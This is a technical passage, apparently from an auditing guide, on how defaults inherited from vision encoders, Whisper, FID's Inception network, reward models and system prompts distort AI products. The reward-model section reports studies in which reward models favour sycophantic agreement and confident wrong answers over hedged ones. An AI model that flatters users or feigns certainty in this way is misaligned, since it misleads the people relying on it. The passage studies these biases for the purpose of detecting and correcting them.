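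Complete systems have improved a great deal. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) lists MMVP scores of 77.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 84.7 for GPT-4o and 86.3 for GPT-5. These scores apparently count single questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores, which count pairs. GPT-5's score matches 259 of 300 questions (86.33 percent) but no whole number of 150 pairs. With 41 wrong answers, GPT-5 would have between 73 and 86 percent of the pairs right, which is still a large advance on GPT-4V. On single questions, it is about 9 points below people. Some of the gain may come from training on similar questions, since the test has been public for years.

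Newer tests still find gaps. *HumanSightBench* (2026) collects visual tasks that people find easy and that nobody can solve from the text alone. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 percent given three attempts at each. This score doesn't show whether the failures come from the encoder or the language model.

Tong and colleagues selected the image pairs in MMVP because CLIP confuses them, so an auditor can't use the scores to estimate how often such confusion occurs in ordinary use. The test also leaves out any detail that both CLIP and DINOv2 miss.

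### Better answers from the same encoder

Tong and colleagues concluded that CLIP could be a bottleneck for the models built on it. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) showed that CLIP's image encoder had captured much of the information that seemed to be missing. They compared CLIP with three generative models, which write answers and contain the same image encoder with the same frozen weights. One test used pairs of photographs in which an object is to the left or right of another.

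| Model | Left/right pairs | MMVP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2% | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 96.1% | 50.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% |

An encoder that can't tell the two photographs in a pair apart can score as low as CLIP's 1.9 percent. CLIP preferred the same caption for both photographs in nearly every pair, so it was right on one and wrong on the other.

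To find the cause, the researchers retrained LLaVA with only the summary vector instead of the patches, and its score on the left/right pairs fell from 69 to 9 percent. The 69 percent is lower than the full version's score in the table because they had retrained that version with a method that needed less compute. They also converted LLaVA into a model that matches images with captions by similarity, as CLIP does. It scored 95 percent when given the question along with the image, and zero without the question. So the patches contained the position of the objects, and the model needed the question to pick out the relevant patches. Tong and colleagues had measured similarity between summary vectors, which would not reveal this.

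Fine-tuning CLIP itself on better captions did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues used LLaVA's training data and added wrong captions with "left" and "right" swapped, but the score stayed between 1 and 2 percent. They kept the image encoder frozen by default and didn't have enough compute to train from scratch, so a new encoder might still be able to learn position from captions that mention it.

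Li and colleagues' reply covers only one CLIP encoder, and they don't claim that generative models always do better. LLaVA still got only 36 percent of the MMVP pairs right. It had scored below 25 percent in the original test, but the researchers used a different method, comparing how strongly the model favored "yes" for each caption, so the rise isn't purely a matter of perception.

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason why a system with a weak encoder can still perform well. The researchers tested whether models could recognize parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in 567 photographs. A patch of fur is hard to identify alone, so the model must combine it with information from its surroundings. The researchers blocked the flow of information between the part and the rest of the picture in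 the encoder, in the language model or in both.

Blocking the exchange between patches in the language model alone made little difference, because it had already happened in the encoder. Recognition collapsed when the exchange was blocked in both, but largely recovered when it was blocked only in the encoder, so the language model was able to carry it out instead. But blocking the exchange left the contents of every patch intact, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can make up for details the encoder never recorded.

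### Telling lost information from unused information

If a system gets a visual detail wrong, the encoder may have lost it, or the language model may have failed to use it. A new encoder helps only in the first case. The usual way to tell the two cases apart is to train a probe, a very simple model, on the encoder's output.

Suppose the system must report whether a safety gate is open. The auditor runs a few hundred labeled photographs through the frozen encoder and saves the vectors. She then fits a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector **e** by a learned weight, adds them up and adds a constant:

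score = **w** · **e** + b

A positive score means "open". If the probe is accurate on photographs of gates that weren't in its training data, the encoder's output contains information about whether a gate is open in a form that is easy to extract.

Probes on a model's encoder have often succeeded at tasks the whole model fails. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on drawings of simple shapes. Two small models did poorly on two of the tasks, but linear probes on their encoders scored at least 99.47 percent. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports the same pattern for judging the slant of a textured surface. A probe on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B explained 99 percent of the variation in slant relative to the line of sight, but the complete model failed the task.

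In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this is. They asked two models about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs, then applied a probe for the relevant object and its attribute to the questions the models got wrong. The probe found the right information in 84 percent of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's.

A probe makes mistakes too, so the researchers calculated how low the true share could be. They added noise to the object in each picture and ran the probe again. They assumed that the probe fails at least as often when the information is truly absent as when noise merely obscures it. It follows that:

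share unused ≥ 1 − (probe's failure rate on the original errors) / (its failure rate after adding noise)

If a probe fails on 15 percent of the errors, and adding noise raises that to 60 percent, then at least 75 percent of the errors involve unused information. The actual lower bounds were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61 percent for Qwen.

The researchers also increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25 percent of the errors where the probe had found the information and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, though three-quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and are well behind current ones. Color, material and shape also appear often in captions, and the share of lost information could be much higher for details that rarely do.

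Both success and failure on a probe can mislead an auditor. A probe may succeed by guessing from context, for example if the open gates in her sample mostly appear in daylight. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work showing that probes can overstate how much a model relies on the picture unless the researcher also removes the image. She should therefore cover the gate in every photograph and retrain the probe. If it still does well, it was using the context rather than the gate. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a more complicated form, so she should try a slightly larger probe and give it the patches as well as the summary.

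Probe scores also rank encoders poorly in general. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three small language models and trained all 210 combinations. The encoders' linear-probe scores correlated at only 0.48 to 0.59 with the average performance of the finished models.

Their own measure, RAVEL, did much better, at 0.82 to 0.90. For a set of captioned images, it finds each image's nearest neighbors according to the encoder and each caption's nearest neighbors according to the language model. The more the two groups overlap, the better the encoder should suit that language model. RAVEL could help a team choose a replacement without training dozens of models. But it predicts an average over 11 benchmarks, and an encoder with a high average might still fail to distinguish an open gate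 from a closed one.

### Whisper and the sentences nobody spoke

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, combines an audio encoder with a decoder that writes the transcript. It sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured this on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

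Later researchers tested Whisper on audio with no speech, so any text it produced was an error. The figures below are for Whisper large-v3. The first comes from Barański and colleagues (2025), as reported in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), and the second from Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*.

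| Test | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues, non-speech audio | Any text | 40% |
| Aparin and colleagues, mostly background noise | A clip that Whisper's own filter accepts as speech | 87% |
| Zolkepli, 42 clips of room tone | Words | 62% |
| Zolkepli, 1,168 non-speech sounds | Words | 90% |
| Zolkepli, the same sounds | Any output, even a period | 100% |

The rates vary with the audio, the settings and the definition, so an auditor should never quote a rate without stating all three. These rates don't conflict with the 1 percent that Koenecke and colleagues found, because the clips in that study contained speech.

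The common explanation is an inherited default in the training data. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with whatever transcripts came with it. Aparin and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that some silence, noise or music was probably paired with unrelated text, which taught the model to connect the two. The invented phrases fit this explanation. A common one, in several languages, is "Thank you for watching", which might appear as a subtitle over the closing music of a video. Zolkepli emphasizes the decoder more, which works like a language model and produces likely text when the audio contains little information. The two accounts can both be true, because the decoder learns which text is likely from the training transcripts.

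The encoder is also involved. Aparin and colleagues trained linear probes on its internal output to predict which noise clips would get past the filter, with an AUROC of about 0.77. Adjusting the encoder's output during use cut the error rate from 87 to 27 percent. English transcription became only slightly worse, but the share of wrong characters on one Chinese test rose from 9 to 60 percent, which a team testing only in English would have missed.

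The fault may also spread to other models. Developers have trained several newer speech models, including Distil-Whisper and Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet, on transcripts that Whisper produced, after filtering out suspicious ones. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes signs of the fault from the training data but doesn't correct it, because the new model gets almost no examples in which the right answer is silence. The argument is plausible, but he didn't measure any of these models, and Canary's developers did add non-speech audio to its training data.

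A model trained to stay silent when nobody is speaking can also miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words on only 9 percent of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered just 41 percent of spoken phrases, compared with 70 percent for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore fine-tuned large-v3 on both silence with an empty transcript and recordings in which a synthetic voice says "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words on 2 percent of the silent clips and recovered 83 percent of spoken phrases, but its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 0.31 to 0.40.

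### Encoders as measuring instruments

Teams also reuse encoders to measure the quality of other models, and then a default can distort decisions about a system that doesn't contain the encoder. The best-known case is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score for image generators. To calculate it, researchers run real and generated images through Inception, a network that Google trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They then compare the two sets of vectors:

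FID = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

μᵣ and μ₉ are the average vectors of the real and generated images, and Σᵣ and Σ₉ are their covariances, which describe how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and zero means the averages and covariances are identical.

Inception learned to keep the features that distinguish ImageNet's classes, which include many dog breeds but no class for human faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2023) selected generated images so that Inception's most likely classes for them occurred in the same proportions as for the real photographs. FID improved substantially, although the images were no better. They also described an accidental case, in which a generator built with an ImageNet-trained network matched a rival's FID even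 though people judged its images to be worse.

Researchers still report FID because it allows comparison with older results, but many now add the same kind of distance calculated with DINOv2 or CLIP. The added distance doesn't depend on ImageNet's classes, but it inherits the defaults of the new encoder. For example, a score based on CLIP's summary vectors might barely change if a generator put objects on the wrong side.

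Before using Whisper to check whether synthetic speech was intelligible, Zolkepli sensibly measured its error rate on real speech in each language and adjusted the passing mark to match. He left out nine languages because Whisper itself was too inaccurate in them.

### Running the check

The auditor begins with the training objective in the provenance record and restates it in a plain sentence, such as "this encoder learned to match web photographs with their captions". She then lists the details the new product depends on and considers whether getting each one wrong would have increased the loss. Mistaking an open gate for a closed one usually would not have increased it, since few captions would mention the gate's position.

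She then builds pairs that differ only in that detail. For the gate, she photographs it open and closed, from the same place and in the same light. With 15 pairs, one pair would move the result by almost 7 points. Even with 150, the standard error is about 4 points for a score near 50 percent. She can also compare the product's own images in two encoders, using the method of Tong and colleagues, which can reveal pairs she wouldn't have thought of. If two images have very similar summary vectors, the detail that differs between them should be tested, but the similarity doesn't prove that the encoder lost it.

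Before probing, she should look at the pictures at the size the encoder receives, because resizing may already have removed the detail. She trains the probe on some gates and tests it on others, so that it can't simply memorize a location, and repeats the test with the gate covered. Finally she puts the same pairs to the whole system, in the wording the product uses, and counts a pair only if both answers are right. The two results together suggest where the fault lies:

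| Probe | Whole system | Probable explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The default does no harm for this detail | Unusual lighting, distance and camera angles |
| Succeeds | Fails | The information is present but unused | Other wordings of the question, then the connector |
| Fails | Fails | The encoder probably lost the detail | A larger probe on the patches, then another encoder |
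| Fails | Succeeds | The probe is too weak, or the system guesses from context | The whole system with the gate covered |

The same steps work for speech, with different pairs. One recording contains only background noise from the room where people will use the product, and the other adds a person saying a short phrase. The auditor counts invented words on the first and missing words on the second, in every language the product supports. If the encoder is used to score outputs, she prepares two sets of outputs that people clearly rate differently and checks that the score ranks them the same way people do.

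## Checking a reward model

A reward model's defaults affect how a language model trained with it behaves. Developers usually leave the reward model out of the finished product because they need it only during training, and a supplier's documentation may not mention it. An auditor therefore has to ask which reward model the developers used, which language model they built it from, and whose judgments they trained it on.

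### How a language model becomes a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that can already follow instructions. They replace its last layer, which calculates how likely each token is to come next, with one that produces a single number. The other layers keep their weights, so the reward model starts with whatever the language model had learned. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) built reward models this way from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

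The developers then train it on pairs of answers to the same question, where a person or another model has already chosen the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that answer A beats answer B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = log [1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))]

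If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the chosen answer has a 73 percent chance of winning and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on comparisons that occur in the data. If no pair compares an answer about ambition with one about friendship, training does little to rank one above the other, and their order may depend on what the base model had learned.

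Developers then use the scores to train another model, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best balance between the two is:

new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z

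β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely and one scores a point higher. With β at 0.5, the better answer ends up with 88 percent of the probability, and with β at 0.1, it gets more than 99.9 percent. A modest difference in scores can therefore become a fixed habit.

A small amount of data can create such a habit. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every answer containing a list from a set of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used list formatting. The version with the list won 51 percent of the time, about as expected from an unbiased model. When the researchers added pairs that favored lists, equal to 0.7 percent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 percent.

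Language models trained with reward models biased toward lists and bold text used more of both. The effect was strongest with training methods that keep scoring the model's newest answers. But even the reward model trained without lists or bold text increased both in a language model that already used them often, so a nearly neutral score on a test of pairs doesn't guarantee that training will leave formatting unchanged.

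*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) comes close to a swap test by training the same language model with reward models of different sizes. The language model tended to earn higher scores by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model (7 billion parameters), but the length stayed much more stable with the largest (72 billion). Reward signals can also spread stranger habits, such as the creature words that OpenAI traced to its "Nerdy" personality.

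### Love and freedom

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether reward models inherit values from their base models. Some of the same researchers had earlier developed exhaustive token search, which gives a reward model a question and has it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks all one-token answers without sampling.

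In that earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used many more questions but fewer answers. They tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public ranking, with six based on Llama and four on Gemma. They wrote 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst, with small changes in wording, such as "greatest" for "best" or "in the world" for "ever". A full search over every question would have taken too much computing, so they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. The first covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals, with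 words like "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships with others, with words like "love" and "friends").

On questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. Familiarity alone would not explain this reversal, because a reward model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would have ranked them highly on both kinds of question.

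The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43). If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a random score from the higher set would be higher than one from the lower set about 61 percent of the time. The preference was also only relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models.

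The second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models did the same for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only care showed the expected reversal when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher on best-thing questions also ranked them higher on worst-thing questions, so something other than values probably explains at least part of those differences.

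### Finding the same difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. They found the same pattern in both the pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

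They also compared the two base models as if one had been the result of training the other. The formula for RLHF shows how to do this. It gives the new probabilities when the reward is known, so it can also give the reward when both sets of probabilities are known. Taking logarithms and rearranging produces:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

Z depends only on the question, so the last term is the same for every answer and doesn't affect the ranking. The rest of the expression is the implicit reward, the reward that would have turned the old model into the new one. Under mild conditions, this works for any two models, even if nobody trained one from the other, so Christian and colleagues could treat Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one.

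The raw ratio has a practical problem. Most tokens are nonsense as answers, and both models give them tiny probabilities, but one tiny number can still be a hundred times larger than another. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, *p* in the old model and *q* in the new one:

mixture-weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

| Old probability | New probability | Log-ratio | Mixture-weighted score |
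|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 4.61 | 0.0000002 |

The second token would count four times as much as the first by the log-ratio alone, although neither model would ever produce it. Its weighted score is almost zero.

To test the score, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, using the prompt format from training, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

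They then compared a small Llama with a small Gemma on the "greatest thing ever" question. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. Some of the other high-scoring tokens, such as "That" and "Un", probably began longer answers, so an auditor using this method has to interpret the list with care. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all of them, and the gap generally grew with model size.

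This method doesn't need a reward model, so a team that can read the probabilities of possible base models can use it to compare them before any preference training.

### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and used identical data and settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 preferences collected by the developer Skywork, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a separate collection. They saved the Skywork-trained models every 1,000 steps and ran a full token search on each saved version.

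With the Skywork data, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training with a gap remaining, and more passes over the same data would probably not have closed it.

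More data helped. In the other collection, about 100,000 pairs offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. The source of the data mattered little. For reward models built on Qwen, which leaned toward communion even more than Gemma did, the gap remained at the largest data size. With the Skywork data, it seemed to widen.

The researchers also examined public reward models trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs and still found a large gap between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The developers of these models had used a different training method, which keeps the language model's original last layer and penalizes changes that would harm its ability to write. This method may also preserve more of the base model's values, but nobody has yet tested that with everything else held equal. An auditor should record the training method as well as the number of preference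 pairs, because a large number alone doesn't show that the base model's influence is gone.

All of these results come from very short answers. The earlier work found similar patterns in searches for high-scoring answers of two or nine tokens, which is some evidence that the patterns extend to longer answers, but real answers are much longer still. The 2026 study also covers only three families of base models and a few kinds of values. Christian and colleagues infer an effect on language models from the highest-scoring tokens, but they did not train any with these reward models to see whether they would write more about love or freedom. The inference is reasonable, given how readily formatting preferences spread, but the size of the effect in a finished product is unknown.

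Whether the inherited preference is a fault depends on the product. An assistant for people planning a career change and one for people caring for a sick parent might reasonably differ in how much they emphasize independence. The auditor's concern is that a team may have made this choice unknowingly by picking a base model for its price or benchmark scores.

### Biases that remain after correction

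Other biases are easier to recognize as faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from 2023 built on the small model DeBERTa.

Length is the best-known bias, and developers have worked hard to remove it. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school math problems with two kinds of right answer, one averaging 171 words and the other padded to 477. A good reward model should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. The old DeBERTa model preferred the right answer more often when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had chosen training data to stop them from rewarding length, and the correction seems to have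 gone too far. Anyone who reuses such a model inherits the correction as a default, which could matter in a product that must give long, careful explanations.

The models also penalized doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models scored a confident wrong answer above the same wrong answer expressed with doubt. Training with such scores could teach a model to sound certain when it shouldn't.

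To measure sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, the researchers selected questions that each reward model got right on its own. They then added a correct or incorrect suggested answer to the user's message. A perfect model would agree with every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Base model | Agreement with wrong suggestions | Agreement with right suggestions |
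|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |

In the table, the two models built on Llama 3.1 8B had different preference training, and their agreement with wrong suggestions differs by 27 points. The two larger Skywork models had the same preference training but different base models, and they differ by only 7 points. Preference training may therefore matter more than the base model for sycophancy, though one comparison of each kind can't establish this.

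Reward models also had two biases that had received less attention. Their scores depended on where the right answer appeared in a list of options, and on whether the text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation between score and style averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4. A team that compares its model with a competitor's by reward score could therefore mistake a style that scores well for better quality.

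Fein and colleagues could repair some of these faults without retraining. They found the direction in the model's internal numbers that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones. If **p** is that direction, with a length of 1, and **h** is the list of internal numbers for an answer, the repair removes the part of **h** that lies along **p**:

new **h** = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

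If **h** is (3, 4) and **p** is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The method reduced the biases involving length and doubt, and reduced position bias in three of the models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1 percent to 69.3 percent at worst. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because any change that reduced agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks. The researchers expect that style bias will also be hard to fix this simply.

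Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct for length, training may push the model toward other features that tend to earn high scores, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. An auditor should therefore repeat all the bias tests after any correction, not only the test that prompted the correction.

### Whose opinions earn high scores

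Many political and social questions have no right answer, but a reward model still ranks the options. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the rankings of seven reward models with the opinions of different groups of people. Its sources included 493 Pew Research Center survey questions, with answers from 60 groups of Americans, and PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people with known backgrounds rated language models' answers.

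Elle gave each reward model a question with every possible answer and converted the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67, 24 and 9 percent. She then measured how far these shares were from those of each group:

alignment = 1 − distance / largest possible distance

On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. These absolute values should be read with caution because they depend partly on how widely a model spreads its scores. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 would change the shares to 87, 12 and 2 percent without changing the order of the answers.

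The ranking of the groups is more informative and was fairly consistent across reward models. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between any two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The best-represented people were from the American South and had less formal education. Elle also found stereotypes about social groups, which varied by model, and no evidence that instructions in the prompt could overcome these biases.

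All seven reward models are several years old, so an auditor shouldn't assume that current ones favor the same groups. The study also can't show whether the opinions came from the base models or from the preference data. But the method is easy to repeat, and a team can replace the American surveys with questions and answers from the people who will use its product.

### Using a reward model outside its original task

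Most preference data consists of written answers to questions, but many products now use models for other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues took eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench and tested them on tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. Each of the 1,500 test items paired a correct call with an incorrect one, and the error was often small, such as a game set up for five players when the user had asked for six.

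Most of the eight reward models did poorly. Large general-purpose language models, asked only to pick the better call, were each right more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then trained their own reward models on 180,000 examples of tool calls, and these did best, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The poor results therefore came from a mismatch in training, not from a limit on what a reward model of that size can learn.

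Smaller changes also cause problems. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models account for a stated preference, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation that suits teenagers. Two of Skywork's second-generation models chose the right answer in 68 and 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment where replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 percent, while translating the questions lowered it only to 70.3 percent. *Reward Auditor* (2025) offers statistical tests for the effects of such changes. On chat questions, all ten kinds of change had a statistically significant effect on one of the Skywork models.

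The same Skywork model led the ranking in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a newer and harder version of the benchmark, with 84 percent. In this version, a reward model usually has to find the one right answer among four. Malik and colleagues also found that how well a score predicts results in use depends on the use. Scores were good predictors for reward models used only to pick the best of several finished answers, as some teams do. Across 113 reward models, scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

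A high benchmark score was much less useful for RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Those that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 percent led to similar results, provided they suited the language model. Results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different base model, or if its training questions differed from those in the RLHF stage. Even a slight mismatch could matter. The language model was a version of Tulu, which descends from Llama 3.1, yet even reward models built on Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 were a poor match. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model, rather than download the finished reward model.

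This advice complicates the choice of values. A team could try to offset Gemma's leaning toward communion by training with a Llama-based reward model, but the result might be worse overall. If it uses the same base model for both, the language model and the reward model are likely to share leanings, and the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point won't remove them. Changing the preference data is probably safer, but experiments by Christian and colleagues suggest it may take 100,000 pairs or more.

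### Comparing candidates before training

An auditor comparing reward models should begin with their provenance records. For each candidate, she needs the base model, the tokenizer, the number and source of the preference pairs, the training method, and any corrections for known biases. A different tokenizer makes RLHF harder to set up, and a different base model is a reason to ask whether the team could retrain the candidate from its recipe.

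Next she tests each candidate on the product's real tasks. She collects questions from the new use and writes one right and one wrong answer to each, basing the wrong answers on the kinds of mistakes the product's model makes. A candidate that can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones is unsuitable, whatever its score on a public benchmark.

She then prepares pairs for each bias that could matter. These might include a short and a long version of the same answer, a hedged right answer and a confident wrong one, and a question with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. With 200 pairs, a result near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a win rate of 53 percent is no cause for concern. She can also add public tests. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses three, including JudgeBiasBench, which covers sycophancy, assertiveness and five other superficial features. If the product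 gives advice about how to live or work, she should also use the reward model to rank one-word answers to a few questions about values, and the team should decide whether the ranking is acceptable.

These pairs show what a reward model gives high scores to, but they don't fully predict what training will do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, developed a better forecast that needs no training run. The auditor takes about 16 answers per question from the language model in its current state and scores them all with both the old and the new reward model, on a common scale. For each question, she calculates the covariance between a feature of the answers, such as length, and the difference between the two scores. She then averages over all questions:

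expected change in feature ∝ average of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

Suppose two of four answers contain a list. The new reward model scores those two 0.6 and 0.4 higher than the old one did, and its scores for the other two differ from the old ones by −0.1 and 0.1. The covariance between containing a list and the change in score is 0.125. Because it is positive, training with the new reward model should produce more lists than training with the old one.

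Wang and colleagues tested this on eight reward models that they had altered to give more or less credit for headers, lists, closing summaries and links to further resources. After recording every forecast, they trained six versions of a small language model with each reward model. Two of the eight reward models made answers reach the length limit, so the researchers excluded them under a rule they had set in advance. For the other six, 20 of the 24 forecasts were in the same direction for every version of the language model, and all 20 were right after 200 training steps. The forecasts explained 82 percent of the change in headers, lists and length.

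A forecast based only on deleting a feature and measuring the drop in score explained 50 percent of the change and failed almost completely on length. Wang and colleagues attribute this to score changes that went beyond the features they could delete. For example, a reward model that gave more credit for headers also gave higher scores to the longer answers that contained them. Only the difference between the old and new scores includes that increase, so an auditor who relied on matched pairs alone would have missed it. When the researchers replaced the original reward model with three trained on more data, the covariance method explained 66 percent of the change.

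The method is less reliable for overall quality. Wang and colleagues also forecast how far the reward model's scores would rise above those of two stronger reward models. Early in training, the forecast ranked the six altered models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. By the end, the correlation was −0.77, so the order had largely reversed. The three real replacements kept their order. The reversal seems to occur mainly when a change reduces the credit for something the language model already does a lot. The two models used as judges were also second-generation Skywork models, the group in which Fein and colleagues found sycophancy and a penalty for doubt, so this measure of quality has inherited defaults too.

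All of this work used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. The auditor should therefore use the forecast to reject bad candidates with little compute. For those that remain, the team can train briefly, sample new answers from the partly trained model, and recalculate the covariances. If a covariance has grown or changed sign, the first forecast no longer applies, and the team should check the answers directly before continuing.

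## Checking system prompts kept from earlier models or products

Old instructions in a system prompt are among the easiest inherited defaults to fix, because a team can edit the prompt in minutes and see the effect at once, whereas changing a reward model requires training again. But they are easy to overlook, because the prompt a team maintains is usually only part of the fixed text its model receives.

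### The layers of standing text

A language model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens. A small program called a chat template builds that sequence from the messages, adding markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. Models learn a particular format during training, and Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen models calls it crucial to use the designated format.

Some templates also contain instructions. The product's prompt and tool descriptions add more, and agents often load project files and "skills", which are instruction files for particular kinds of task.

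| Layer | Who usually writes it | How it can outlast its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The model's maker | Other developers copy it into models they derive from the original |
| Default system prompt | The maker of the model or of the software that runs it | It takes effect whenever a product supplies no prompt |
| Product prompt | The product team | The team changes the model and keeps the text |
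| Tool descriptions | Whoever built the tool | They still urge the model to use the tool, as an older model needed |
| Project files, skills and saved memories | Users and other teams | Nobody reviews them when the model changes |

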